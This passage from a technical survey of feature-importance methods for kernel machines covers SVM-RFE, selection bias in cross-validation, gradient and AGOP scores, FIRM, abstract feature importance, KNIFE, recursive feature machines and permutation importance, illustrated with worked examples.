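Weston and colleagues looked for the features that make R²‖w‖² smallest. Trying all subsets is impossible, so instead of including or excluding each feature, they multiplied it by a continuous scaling factor and adjusted the factors by gradient descent. On the colon data, over 50 random splits, a linear SVM had a test error of 12.8% with 15 genes chosen this way, 17% with 15 genes chosen by single-gene correlation, and 13% with all 2,000 genes. In a face-detection task, the SVM did best with all of its features, so selection saved computing time but did not improve accuracy.

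Rakotomamonjy used such bounds in RFE's backward elimination and compared three quantities: ‖w‖², R²‖w‖² and a tighter bound, the span estimate, which depends on how far each support vector lies from the span of the others. For each quantity, Rakotomamonjy measured either its value after a feature's removal or its sensitivity to a small change in the feature's scale. The tighter bound did not give a better ranking. On the problem with 52 features and 50 training cases, the span estimate with fixed αᵢ gave an error of 49%, no better than guessing, and retraining reduced this to 11%. The fixed αᵢ hurt, according to Rakotomamonjy, because this bound depends closely on their exact values. The sensitivity of ‖w‖² gave the most consistent results across the data sets. In a linear machine it produces the same ranking as RFE.

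Features can also be ranked by the weights of the terms in the RBF kernel's power series, up to some degree. In example A, however, every term with a non-zero weight contains both x₁ and x₂, and the term x₁x₂ alone accounts for 72% of ‖w‖². A score that counts only single-feature terms would therefore be zero for both features, while including the shared terms brings back the problem of dividing their weight.

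Sanz, Valim and colleagues (2018), in *SVM-RFE*, kept the elimination loop but replaced ΔJ with scores that an analyst can plot. In their pseudo-samples method, one feature moves through its range in equal steps while the others stay at their mean or median. The score is the median absolute deviation of the resulting decision values, a measure of spread that extreme values barely affect. Two other variants plot the training cases on a plane through the kernel space. For each case, they compare the direction in which a feature grows fastest with the direction in which the machine's output grows, where the output is either the predicted values or the decision function. The loop then removes the feature whose average angle is closest to the median angle of all features.

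The simulations used 100 data sets, each with 50 patients and 30 normally distributed features in groups with correlations from about 0 to 0.8. The researchers compared the average rank that each method gave to the features used to generate the outcome, survival time. In the two simplest of six scenarios, all four methods found the relevant features. When only one feature mattered, ΔJ was the only score that did not also raise the ranks of the seven features correlated with it, but it alone missed the relevant features when two correlated features and their product mattered. When the effects included a product and a square, the pseudo-samples method identified the three relevant features clearly better than the others.

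Sanz and colleagues conclude that their methods generally do better than ΔJ and that the pseudo-samples method does best. Their simulations favour pseudo-samples in one respect, because every feature in a product also had an effect of its own. The features in Example A have no separate effects. With x₂ at its mean of 0, f_A = a·g(x₁)·g(0) = 0 for every x₁, so the pseudo-samples score is zero for both features, while ΔJ is 2.68. Sanz and colleagues allow other fixed values, and the score would be positive with x₂ at 1, but the analyst would have to know to choose that value.

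### Units, pairs and the order of removal

A four-case example shows two weaknesses of the squared weight together. The positive cases are (0, 2) and (1, 0.8), and the negative cases are (0, −2) and (−1, −0.8). The maximum-margin solution is w = (0.6, 0.5) with b = 0, so the squared weights are 0.36 and 0.25, and RFE removes feature 2. But feature 2 is the better feature, because it separates the classes by itself and feature 1, which is 0 in one case of each class, does not.

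The reason is that wⱼ² measures the change in ‖w‖ and ignores the constraints on the training cases. Aksu and colleagues point out that after removing feature j, with the other weights unchanged, the margin is the smallest value of

(yᵢf(xᵢ) − yᵢxᵢⱼwⱼ) / √(‖w‖² − wⱼ²)

over the training cases. RFE considers only the denominator. In the example, the numerator falls to 0 for the case (0, 2) when feature 2 goes, but never below 0.4 when feature 1 goes. Aksu and colleagues remove the feature that leaves the largest margin. On a data set of national flags with 20 training cases, this gave wider margins and a lower overall test error than RFE.

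The second weakness is that the ranking depends on the features' units. If we rescale both features in the example to variance 1, the squared weights become 0.18 and 0.58. RFE now removes feature 1, although the boundary separates exactly the same points as before. Guyon and colleagues standardised every gene and reported that this step strongly affects the method. Standardising makes the scores comparable, but it also means choosing to treat one standard deviation of each feature as an equal amount.

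RFE never restores a feature, so removing one useful feature by mistake can cause it to remove another. Once RFE removes x₁ in example A, the score of x₂ falls from 2.68 to zero, and RFE will then remove x₂ before any feature that correlates with the label by chance.

The subsets that RFE produces are also nested, so the pair it selects always contains the single feature it selects. Suppose that a disease depends on the sum of two measurements, and a third measurement records that sum with some error. The third is the best single predictor, but the first two form the best pair, so no single ranking can produce both subsets. Guyon and colleagues tried searching over combinations of genes instead. They easily found a pair with no leave-one-out errors on the leukaemia training data, but it misclassified 13 of the 34 test samples.

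According to Sanz and colleagues, the feature in place p is the least relevant one in a model that contains the top p features, so the order of removal does not rank features by individual importance. In example B, x₁ and x₃ tie for the first removal. If the software removes x₃ first, the score of x₁ rises from 0.28 to 2.68, and x₁ then ties with x₂ for first place. Depending on how the software breaks ties, x₁ can rank first, second or third, and x₂, the only strongly relevant feature, can rank below it. In real data, small changes can reorder a gene list in the same way, and a feature may get a large weight by cancelling noise in another.

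### When selection happens outside cross-validation

Accuracy after elimination is the usual evidence that the surviving features matter, but it is easily overstated when the test data were also used to select those features. Suppose there are ten patients and 2,000 yes-or-no features, each set by a coin toss. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten diagnoses, so about two will. An analyst who selects one of these and then runs leave-one-out cross-validation finds no errors, because the left-out patient's data were used to select the feature. On new patients, the feature is right half the time. If the analyst instead repeats the selection for each left-out patient, using only the other nine, about four features match all nine, and each has an even chance of matching the tenth. The estimated error then averages 50%, which is the true rate.

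Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed that published results for RFE contained this error. They randomly split the colon data in half 50 times, each time running RFE on one half and testing on the other. The lowest test error for any number of genes was 17.5%, with 26 genes. Guyon and colleagues had reported a leave-one-out error of zero after selecting genes on all 62 samples. Using all the samples, Ambroise and McLachlan estimated the bias at 10 to 15 percentage points for the colon data and 2 to 3 points for the leukaemia data, where the classes are easier to separate.

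They then shuffled the class labels of the colon samples, so that no gene could carry real information, and repeated RFE on 20 such data sets. The uncorrected leave-one-out error was still close to zero with 128 genes and only about 10% with eight. The corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%.

The remedy is to treat selection as part of training. In ten-fold cross-validation, the analyst sets aside a tenth of the cases, runs the entire elimination on the rest, and tests the resulting classifier on the tenth set aside, repeating this for each tenth. Ambroise and McLachlan prefer ten folds to leave-one-out because the estimate varies less. They also recommend a version of the bootstrap, which repeats the selection on samples drawn with replacement. Each repetition may select different genes, so the corrected error applies to the whole procedure rather than to one list of genes.

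The corrected figures also show that elimination did not noticeably improve accuracy. For both data sets, the error stayed roughly constant until about 64 genes remained and then rose sharply. RFE therefore made the gene list much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy.

A separate test set does not solve the problem if the analyst also uses it to decide how many features to keep. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes this as a less severe form of selection bias. The perfect leukaemia result with eight or 16 genes is an example, because Guyon and colleagues reported the list sizes that did best on the 34 test samples.

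## Ranking features by slope, range and learned scale

Recursive elimination scores a feature by removing it from the kernel. Other methods leave the trained machine unchanged and vary its inputs. A small change to a feature at one point gives the slope of the decision function there, while varying the feature over its whole range shows how the output responds across that range. A third group of methods gives each feature its own scale in the kernel and ranks the features by their learned scales.

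### The slope at a single point

The decision function of an RBF machine is the constant b plus one smooth bump, αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), for each support vector. The derivative of the exponent is −2γ(x − xᵢ), so the chain rule gives the gradient

**∇f(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ(x − xᵢ)k(xᵢ, x).**

Entry j of the gradient is the slope of f in feature j at the point x. Everything in the formula is available from a trained machine.

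In example A, 2γ = 1 and every αᵢ is about 1.34. At the corner (1, 1), the two support vectors with x₁ = 1 add nothing to the slope in x₁, because their difference from x in that feature is zero. The neighbour (−1, 1), with a negative label and a similarity of e⁻², adds 1.34 × 2 × e⁻² ≈ 0.36. The opposite corner (−1, −1) subtracts 1.34 × 2 × e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.05. The slope in x₁ is about 0.31, and by symmetry both features have slopes of this size at every corner, though the signs vary.

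At the centre, (0, 0), the four support vectors are equally similar to x and their contributions cancel. Both slopes are zero there, so an analyst who computed the gradient only for the average case would conclude that neither feature matters. At (0, 1), halfway between two corners, the slope in x₁ is 1.40. It falls to zero near (1.2, 1) and is negative beyond that point. Moving x₁ from −1 to 1 along the edge x₂ = 1 raises f by 2, so the average slope is 1, about three times the slope at either end.

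The slopes at the corners are small because f levels off near the training cases. This can distort a ranking, as the other worked examples show:

| Example and feature | Change in f when it alone flips | Size of slope at training cases |
|---|---|---|
| A: x₁ or x₂ | 2 | 0.31 |
| A with noise: the noise feature | 0 | 0.24 |
| B: x₂ | 2 | 0.31 |
| B: x₁ or its copy x₃ | 1 | 0.04 |

Flipping the noise feature leaves f unchanged, but f is slightly higher between the two values than at either of them, so the feature's slope is three quarters that of a relevant feature. In example B, the support vectors that differ from a case in x₁ also differ in x₃, so their similarity to it is at most e⁻⁴ and they barely affect the slope. A noise feature added to example B would again have a slope of 0.24, and a ranking by slope would place it above both x₁ and x₃.

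### Averaging the slopes over the data

Averaging signed slopes would let positive and negative values cancel. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) avoids this by averaging products of slopes:

**AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.**

For p features this is a p × p matrix. The jth diagonal entry is the average squared slope in feature j, which can serve as an importance score. The entry in row j and column k is the average product of the slopes in features j and k, so its sign shows whether the output tends to change in the same direction when either feature increases.

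In example A, both squared slopes are 0.31² ≈ 0.098 at every corner. The product of the two slopes is +0.098 at two corners and −0.098 at the other two, so it averages to zero. The AGOP is therefore 0.098 times the identity matrix, which correctly ranks the features as equal but doesn't show that they interact.

In example B, the diagonal entry is 0.098 for x₂ and 0.0014 for each of x₁ and x₃. The entry linking x₁ and x₃ is also 0.0014. Because this off-diagonal entry equals the two diagonal ones, the slopes in x₁ and x₃ are equal at every training case. This is a sign that the machine treats the two features as one, which the diagonal entries alone cannot show.

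Like squared weights, slopes depend on the features' units. A formula that Friedman proposed in 2001, which Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009) review in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, corrects for this by including the feature's variance:

Iⱼ = √E[(∂f/∂xⱼ)² · Var(xⱼ)].

The corrected score measures the typical change in output per standard deviation of the feature. In example A, both features have variance 1, so both score 0.31.

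### The expected output at each value of a feature

A slope in one feature holds all the others still. Zien and colleagues object that in real data a change in one feature often comes with changes in others, which also affect the output. Their Feature Importance Ranking Measure (FIRM) therefore uses the average output among cases that share a feature value. It has two steps:

1. For each value t of feature j, compute the expected output q(t) = E[f(X) | Xⱼ = t].
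2. Take the standard deviation of q(t) over the values that the feature takes in the data.

If q is flat, the score is zero. For a feature with two equally common values, the score is half the difference between the two expected outputs.

FIRM differs from a slope most clearly in a linear machine whose features have variance 1. Suppose two features have a correlation of ρ and the machine uses only the first, with weights (w₁, 0). The slopes are w₁ and 0, but FIRM gives w₁ and ρw₁. A feature that the machine ignores gets a high score if it is a close copy of one that the machine uses. Zien and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a method that selects among near-copies may choose one arbitrarily, and FIRM compensates for the choice. But an analyst checking whether a machine uses a forbidden feature cannot rely on FIRM, because the score does not distinguish using the feature from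 using something correlated with it.

In example A, positive and negative outputs cancel at each value of x₁ and of x₂, so both features score zero. All three features in example B also score zero. FIRM partly remedies this because it can score any quantity computed from the inputs. For the product x₁x₂ in example A, the expected outputs are 1 and −1, and the score is 1. However, the analyst has to think of testing the product. With 50 features, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples to try.

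Zien and colleagues tested FIRM on the logical formula "x₁, or neither x₁ nor x₂", which is false only when x₁ is false and x₂ is true. They trained an SVM with a degree-2 polynomial kernel on all eight combinations of x₁, x₂ and an irrelevant third variable. In the kernel space, x₂ had the largest weight and the pair "x₁ and x₂" had the next largest. FIRM instead gave the highest score to "x₁ and not x₂", which makes the formula true. When the researchers applied FIRM to the true labels instead of the SVM's output, it identified "not x₁ and x₂", the one combination that makes the formula false. The two FIRM results differed because the SVM had not learned the formula exactly, so FIRM was applied to two different functions.

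Computing FIRM exactly requires the distribution of all the other features at each value of the feature being scored, and this distribution is rarely known. The calculation is manageable for binary features. For normally distributed features, Zien and colleagues approximate it by multiplying the gradient at the mean by the features' covariances. As Example A shows, this approximation gives every feature a score of zero when the machine's gradient is zero at the mean, however much its output varies elsewhere.

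A successor from 2016 addresses the problem with interactions. Vidovic, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Importance Measure for Non-linear Learning Algorithms*, multiply the output by a second quantity φ(X), which the analyst chooses, before averaging:

S(t) = E[f(X)φ(X) | Xⱼ = t].

With φ = 1, S is FIRM's expected output. In example A, setting φ(X) = x₂ gives S = 1 at x₁ = 1 and S = −1 at x₁ = −1, which reveals the effect of x₁. The kernel version of the measure replaces the product with a kernel-based test of statistical dependence, which also detects nonlinear relationships. Vidovic and colleagues conclude that their measure can find features that matter only through interactions. In example A, however, the output over all four cases is statistically independent of x₁, so no test of dependence between those two alone can detect the effect of x₁. The analyst has to examine x₁ and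 x₂ together or hold x₂ fixed.

Vidovic and colleagues tested the kernel version on an RBF machine that recognised handwritten digits. For the digit three, the highest-scoring pixels included those that would turn a three into an eight. Blurring pixels in order of their scores reduced accuracy much faster than blurring them at random. They used 1,000 sampled images to balance accuracy against running time, which rose steeply with the sample size.

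### Bounding the output over a whole region

Slopes and averages both depend on which points the analyst evaluates. Pal and colleagues avoid choosing points by calculating with all inputs in a region at once. Their method, abstract feature importance (AFI), comes from abstract interpretation, a technique for proving what a computer program can and cannot output. It works as follows:

1. Replace each feature by a symbolic range. A feature between −1 and 1 becomes ε₁, a symbol that stands for any number in that interval.
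2. Carry out the machine's calculation with these symbols. Additions and multiplications by constants are exact. Where the calculation needs a square or an exponential, use a linear approximation and add its largest possible error to a separate remainder.
3. Write the result as a₀ + a₁ε₁ + … + aₚεₚ + aᵣεᵣ, where the last term is the remainder. The importance of feature j is |aⱼ|.

The scores are global if the region covers the whole input space and local if it is a small box around one case. Neither version needs labels or data.

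Pal and colleagues illustrate the method with two support vectors, (−0.5, 1) with label −1 and (0.5, −1) with label +1, each with a weight of 0.5, and b = 0. With a linear kernel and both features between −1 and 1, the calculation is

−0.5(−0.5ε₁ + ε₂) + 0.5(0.5ε₁ − ε₂) = 0.5ε₁ − ε₂.

The scores are 0.5 and 1, the sizes of the linear machine's weights. With the polynomial kernel (x·x′ + 1)² and the same support vectors, the method returns ε₁ − 2ε₂ + εᵣ, so the scores are 1 and 2. These scores are correct, and the remainder εᵣ comes only from the approximation. The second support vector is the first with its signs reversed, so the squared terms cancel and the decision function is exactly x₁ − 2x₂. Its true range is −3 to 3, while the symbolic result gives −4 to 4.

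In other machines, the remainder contains the real effect. In example A, over the square from −1 to 1, the linear approximation of each support vector's bump rises towards that vector's corner. The corners (1, 1) and (1, −1) have opposite labels, so their contributions to the coefficient of ε₁ cancel, as do those of the other two corners. Both features score zero, and the entire output is in the remainder, which AFI's definition leaves out because all features influence it. A small box around one corner would give positive scores, because the coefficients there approach the slope times the half-width of the box.

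To test AFI, Pal and colleagues trained linear, polynomial and RBF SVMs on three data sets: Adult (whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year), Compas (the risk of reoffending) and German (credit ratings). For a baseline, they sampled thousands of random inputs and counted how often changing one numerical feature altered the predicted class. They converted all scores to whole-number grades and measured the distance between each method's grades and the baseline's.

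On the German data, with 10,000 samples and changes of up to 0.4, AFI was closer to the baseline than permutation importance for all three machines. The distances were 1.73 and 4.24 for the RBF machine, 1.0 and 3.16 for the linear one, and 4.47 and 5.74 for the polynomial one. AFI was also closer in most of the other comparisons. On Compas, the two methods tied for the RBF machine, and permutation importance was closer for the polynomial one. Pal and colleagues attribute the polynomial result to loose bounds. On that machine, their method could guarantee a stable prediction under 5% noise for only 0.5% of the test cases.

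The baseline favours AFI because it and AFI both measure how the machine responds to changed inputs, while permutation importance measures prediction error. The results therefore support AFI as a guide to a machine's sensitivity, but not as a guide to how much each feature contributes to accuracy. The difference in speed is clearer, since AFI took 0.48 seconds for the RBF machine on Adult and permutation importance took about seven hours.

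For single predictions, Pal and colleagues compared AFI with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the machine's outputs around one case. They had no common baseline for the two methods, so they could only measure the distance between the grades, averaged over 200 test cases. For the RBF machine on Adult, the distance was 2.04 when AFI used a box of ±0.1 around each case, 0.51 with a box of ±0.3, and 0.01 when AFI covered the whole input space. LIME's grades are meant to be local, but they were almost the same as AFI's global ones, perhaps because LIME samples from a wide neighbourhood. The agreement was weaker on the German data, with distances of about 2 for the RBF machine and more than 5 for the polynomial one.

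### A separate scale for each feature

The methods so far take the kernel as given. An ordinary RBF kernel has one γ for all features, but nothing prevents it from having one for each:

k(x, x′) = exp(−γ₁(x₁ − x₁′)² − … − γₚ(xₚ − xₚ′)²).

Analysts often write γⱼ as 1/(2ℓⱼ²) and call ℓⱼ the length-scale of feature j. It is roughly how far the feature has to change before two cases stop being similar. A feature with a very long length-scale hardly affects the kernel, so analysts commonly tune the length-scales and treat the features with the shortest ones as the most relevant.

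Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *RKHS-SHAP*, list three weaknesses of this practice:

- Length-scales describe the whole model and cannot explain a single prediction. A feature that matters overall may not matter for a particular patient.
- Analysts usually choose length-scales by cross-validation from a list of candidate values that they wrote themselves, so their own assumptions enter the explanation.
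- Length-scales for different types of data, such as a yes-or-no feature and a continuous one, are hard to compare.

The worked examples show two more problems with ranking features by learned scale. In example A, the hard-margin machine fits the four corners for any positive γ₁ and γ₂, and its output always has the sign of x₁x₂. A machine with γ₁ = 5 and γ₂ = 0.05 therefore predicts the same class at every point as one with the values swapped. Ranking by scale would put x₁ far above x₂ in the first machine and far below it in the second, although the two features play identical roles in the rule. In example B, x₁ and its copy x₃ are equal in every training case, so only the sum γ₁ + γ₃ affects the kernel matrix. Training can split that sum between them in any proportion, including giving all of it to one.

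KNIFE, the method that Allen proposed as a remedy for noise features, learns the scales together with the machine. It gives each feature a weight wⱼ between 0 and 1 inside the kernel and minimises

prediction loss + λ₁αᵀKα + λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ,

where K is the weighted kernel matrix and α holds the case weights. The last term charges a price for every weight, which drives the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first fits the case weights with the feature weights fixed, which is an ordinary SVM problem. It then fixes the case weights, replaces the kernel with a linear approximation in the feature weights, and adjusts those.

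Allen tested KNIFE on the simulation in which one class surrounds the other in four features, this time with six noise features added. Over 50 repetitions with 100 training cases each, all methods used a degree-2 polynomial kernel:

| Method | Average test error |
|---|---|
| SVM with all ten features | 19.2% |
| SVM after testing features one at a time | 36.9% |
| SVM after recursive elimination | 19.4% |
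| KNIFE | 11.4% |
| Best possible classifier | 6.1% |

Testing features one at a time did badly because each true feature helps mainly in combination with the others. Recursive elimination did no better than using all ten features, while KNIFE removed more than half of the avoidable error.

KNIFE's accuracy still depended on the kernel. In a regression problem with sine-shaped effects and five noise features, KNIFE with an RBF kernel had a squared error of 3.55, against 6.12 for ordinary kernel regression. With a polynomial kernel, its error was 6.86, worse than with no feature weights. On real recordings, KNIFE with an RBF kernel distinguished two vowels with an error of 8.3%, against 19.1% for the ordinary SVM, and used six of the ten features. For some other pairs of vowels, it did no better than the SVM.

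A feature with a weight of zero may still be relevant. In one run of the simulation with two nested classes, KNIFE kept only two of the four true features over much of the range of penalties, although all four have identical roles. The objective also has many local minima, so the result depends on the starting weights, and Allen recommends trying several random starts and keeping the best. For nonlinear kernels, the algorithm uses squared weights, and a weight that reaches zero stays at zero. In example B, the squared weights would favour keeping only one of the two copies, because for a given value of w₁² + w₃² the sum w₁ + w₃ is smallest when one of the weights is zero. Which copy is kept would depend on the starting weights.

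### Recursive feature machines

The gradient matrix offers another way to set the scales. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed the recursive feature machine (RFM), which feeds the slopes of a trained machine back into its kernel:

1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix, so that all features count equally.
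2. Fit a kernel machine in which the squared distance between two cases is (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′).
3. Replace M with the AGOP of the fitted machine.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.

Features with steeper slopes thus get more weight in the distance. The off-diagonal entries of M also let the machine stretch the space along combinations of features, such as the sum of two measurements. Radhakrishnan and colleagues fit the machine by kernel regression instead of SVM training and mainly use the Laplace kernel, which uses the distance instead of its square.

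In Example A with its noise feature, kernel regression that fits the labels exactly produces the same function as the hard-margin SVM, so the slopes are already known. The weights of x₁, x₂ and the noise start at 1, 1 and 1. After the first update they are 0.098, 0.098 and 0.057, which hardly separates the noise from the rest. But these smaller weights make the kernel much wider, and the refitted machine comes close to the product x₁x₂, which does not change with the noise feature. After the second update the weights are 0.82, 0.82 and 0.003.

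The result depends on the kernel's width. Suppose the analyst rescales the weights after each update so that they add up to 3. With γ = 0.5, the kernel then stays narrow, and after two updates the noise has a weight of 1.14 while the relevant features have only 0.93 each. With γ = 1/6, the same procedure reduces the weight of the noise to 0.01.

Recent theory explains why the first fit can contain useful slopes even when it is inaccurate. In *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) study targets that depend on only a few weighted sums of d features that each equal 1 or −1. If the target is a polynomial of degree 4, accurate kernel regression needs on the order of d⁴ cases, or 100 million for 100 features. But if the linear part of the target involves all the relevant sums, the AGOP can identify them from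 slightly more than d cases. One RFM update then stretches the relevant directions and leaves the others almost unchanged. In simulations with 100 features, the AGOP found the right directions while the prediction error was still large, and further updates improved both.

The theorem requires that no single feature carry too much of the relevant directions, which excludes a target that depends on just two features out of many, as in example A with added noise. In simulations where each relevant sum involved only about four features, Zhu and colleagues report that recovery seems to work more widely than the proof guarantees. For a simpler, linear version of RFM, *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error in the learned matrix shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so quadrupling the number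 of training cases halves the error.

Symmetry in the training data can mislead the procedure. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) trained RFMs to add two numbers modulo 61. When the training set contained every pair except those of the form (a, a), an RFM with a Gaussian kernel got all the held-out pairs wrong. Moving one randomly chosen pair out of the training set raised its accuracy to 98%. The original training set contained (b, a) whenever it contained (a, b), and removing one pair broke this symmetry. Example A is also symmetric, so its AGOP treats x₁ and x₂ alike, which happens to be right in that case.

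### A reweighted machine is a different machine

The AGOP of an existing SVM describes that SVM, but the matrix M at the end of an RFM run describes a different machine, with another kernel and other case weights. In example A with noise, the original machine has a slope of 0.24 in the noise feature at every training case. The final RFM weight of 0.003 correctly indicates that the noise is useless for predicting the label, but it does not mean that the original machine's output hardly responds to the noise. KNIFE and tuned length-scales also describe a different machine. If a hospital already uses an RBF machine with a single γ, none of these three methods explains its predictions. They offer a replacement whose features are easier to rank. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, a 2026 comparison of kernel models, likewise treats RFMs as a new family of kernel machines that can learn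 features, which ordinary ones cannot.

The RFM may also predict better than the SVM. Across 121 classification data sets, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found an average accuracy of 85.4% for the RFM and 81.8% for an SVM with a Gaussian kernel. Kernel regression with the same Laplace kernel as the RFM, but without reweighting, reached 83.8%. The learned matrix therefore accounts for 1.6 percentage points of the RFM's advantage over the SVM, and the change of kernel and fitting method accounts for the other 2 points.

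A model can become more accurate on test data by giving more weight to features that an analyst would not want it to use. In one experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a small star to the corner of photographs of planes and trucks, and the star's colour indicated the class. As an RFM trained on 553 of these images gradually concentrated its weights on the star, its test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100%. The weights correctly showed that the model relied on the star rather than on the planes or trucks.

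### Different features in different regions

A single matrix M applies the same scales everywhere. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by combining RFMs with a decision tree. The algorithm fits a quick RFM to a sample of the data and takes the direction in which its output varies most, the top eigenvector of the AGOP. It splits the data at the median along that direction and repeats the process until each part is small enough, typically at most 60,000 cases. It then trains a separate RFM on each part.

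In a synthetic example, the target depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive, and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ when it is not. xRFM made its first split on x₀ and then found the right three features on each side. According to Beaglehole and colleagues, an ordinary RFM would mark all seven features as relevant without showing where each one matters. In data on New York taxi rides, pickup location was important for predicting the tip in one subset of rides and less important in another.

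xRFM also predicts well. On TALENT, a benchmark of 300 data sets, it had the lowest error of 32 methods across the 100 regression tasks and ranked third on the 200 classification tasks. The competitors included gradient-boosted trees and TabPFN-v2, a neural network pre-trained for tables. On TabArena-Lite, a collection of 51 data sets, xRFM was among the top three methods for regression. On 17 large data sets with 70,000 to 500,000 cases, it came first in regression and second in classification. Much of this success may come from tuning, since xRFM also searches over kernel shapes and widths and over whether to use the full AGOP or only its diagonal.

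These benchmarks measure predictions rather than rankings, but Beaglehole and colleagues also offer some checks on the rankings. For California house prices, longitude had the largest diagonal entry, which fits the higher prices near the coast. For breast cancer, it was the average number of concave points in the biopsy image, a known sign of malignancy. Plausible features are weak evidence, though, because an analyst can find reasons for many different rankings after seeing them. Beaglehole and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to establish how well the AGOP works as an explanation, particularly compared with Shapley values.

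## Permutation importance and inputs the data never contain

Slopes and symbolic ranges require the formula of a trained machine, and learned scales require a new machine. Permutation importance needs only predictions. The analyst shuffles the values of one feature among the cases, leaves the labels and the other features in place, and measures how much the error rises:

**importance of feature j = (1/n) Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ\*)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]**

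Here xᵢ\* is case i with its shuffled value of feature j, and the loss L is any measure of the error on one case.

Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, measuring each tree's error on the cases left out of that tree's training sample. A trained model requires a value for every feature, so an analyst cannot simply leave one out. According to the ELI5 documentation, noise can replace the feature's values if it has the same distribution, and the simplest way to get such noise is to shuffle those values among the cases.

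Analysts often use permutation importance for kernel machines. ELI5 does not directly support scikit-learn's SVM classifier when the kernel is nonlinear, and its documentation offers permutation importance instead. Shen, Ong and colleagues (2008) published an early version specifically for SVMs in *Feature Selection via Sensitivity Analysis of SVM Probabilistic Outputs*. They scored a feature by how much the SVM's predicted probabilities differ with and without it. This difference is hard to compute exactly, so they proposed four approximations, two of which shuffle the feature's values among the training cases.

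### Scores for the two worked examples

A natural loss for an SVM is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf), which equals the shortfall ξ in the training objective. It is 0 for a case on or beyond the margin on its correct side, 1 for a case on the decision boundary, and 2 when f = −y. Both example machines have f = y on every training case, so their loss before shuffling is 0.

In example A, randomly reassigning x₁ flips a case's value to its opposite half the time and leaves it unchanged otherwise. A flip changes f to −y, which gives a loss of 2. The average loss over all reassignments is therefore 1.0, and the same is true for x₂.

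In example B, shuffling x₂ again raises the loss by 1.0. Shuffling x₁ while its copy x₃ stays in place produces points such as (−1, x₂, 1), where f_B is 0 and the loss is 1. Half of the reassignments produce such points, so x₁ scores 0.5. Shuffling x₃ instead gives the same score. Both scores come entirely from inputs where x₁ and x₃ differ, and the data contain no such inputs.

The noise feature added to example A scores 0, although its slope was three quarters that of a relevant feature.

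### Choices the formula leaves open

With accuracy instead of hinge loss, the score of x₁ in example B depends on which class the software assigns when f = 0. If it always assigns the same class, shuffling x₁ lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points and shuffling x₂ lowers it by 50. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) gives as its main definition the loss after shuffling divided by the loss before, so a score of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss. This ratio is undefined for the two worked machines because their original loss is zero, but the difference between the two losses is still defined.

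A single shuffle of x₁ in example A leaves every case unchanged with probability 1/6 (a score of 0), flips two cases with probability 2/3 (a score of 1) and flips all four with probability 1/6 (a score of 2). Averaging over 30 shuffles reduces the standard deviation of the score from 0.58 to about 0.11. Fisher and colleagues avoid the randomness by pairing every case with the feature value of every other case. Excluding each case's own value multiplies all the scores above by 4/3, which does not change their ranking. This method takes n(n − 1) predictions per feature for n cases, so they also offer a version that needs fewer, which splits the sample in half and swaps the feature's values between the halves.

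A kernel machine makes each prediction by computing the input's similarity to every support vector. With 1,000 cases, 100 features, ten shuffles per feature and 500 support vectors, permutation importance requires 500 million similarity computations.

*The data.* According to scikit-learn, shuffling held-out data shows which features contribute most to performance on new cases, and a feature that matters only on the training data may be causing the model to overfit. Suppose that x₃ in example B is the coin toss that matched x₁ in the training data only by accident. The machine and its training scores are unchanged, but on new cases the scores are different:

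| Feature | Score on the training cases | Score on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| x₃ (coin toss) | 0.5 | 0 |

The zero correctly indicates that x₃ does not help on new cases. But the machine predicted better when retrained without x₃, so including it does harm. Shuffling cannot detect this harm because it replaces one coin toss with another, and the machine predicts equally badly with both.

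Fisher and colleagues prove that when the sample is large relative to the flexibility of the class of models, the score computed on the training data is close to the true score for every model in the class at once. A separate test set is then not strictly necessary. An RBF machine with four training cases is far from meeting the condition on sample size.

### Where an RBF machine has learned nothing

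When an input is far from every support vector, its similarity to each of them in an RBF machine is close to zero, so f(x) is close to the constant b. The machine therefore assigns any sufficiently distant input the class given by the sign of b. *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) uses this fact to prove that the region an RBF machine classifies as positive is bounded if and only if b is negative.

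In example B, the shuffled point (−1, 1, 1) is not that far from the training data. Its two nearest support vectors have opposite labels and each has a similarity of e⁻² ≈ 0.135 to it, so their contributions cancel, as do those of the other two. With γ = 5 instead of 0.5, the largest similarity at this point would be e⁻²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The output would still be 0, but because no training case is nearby.

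Such points distort a feature's score for reasons that have little to do with the feature. Suppose a machine classifies every case correctly in a data set where 90% of the cases are negative, and shuffling some feature moves every case far from the support vectors. Accuracy then falls by 10 percentage points if b is negative, because the machine classifies every case as negative, but by 90 points if b is positive, because it classifies every case as positive. With hinge loss and classes of equal size, the average loss at distant points is 1 for any b between −1 and 1, because the loss is 1 − b for positive cases and 1 + b for negative ones.

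How often shuffling produces points far from the support vectors depends on γ and on how the features are related. If the features are independent, a shuffled case resembles cases that could occur, and with enough data some support vector is likely to be nearby. If two features are closely related, such as age and year of birth, most shuffled cases combine values that never occur together.

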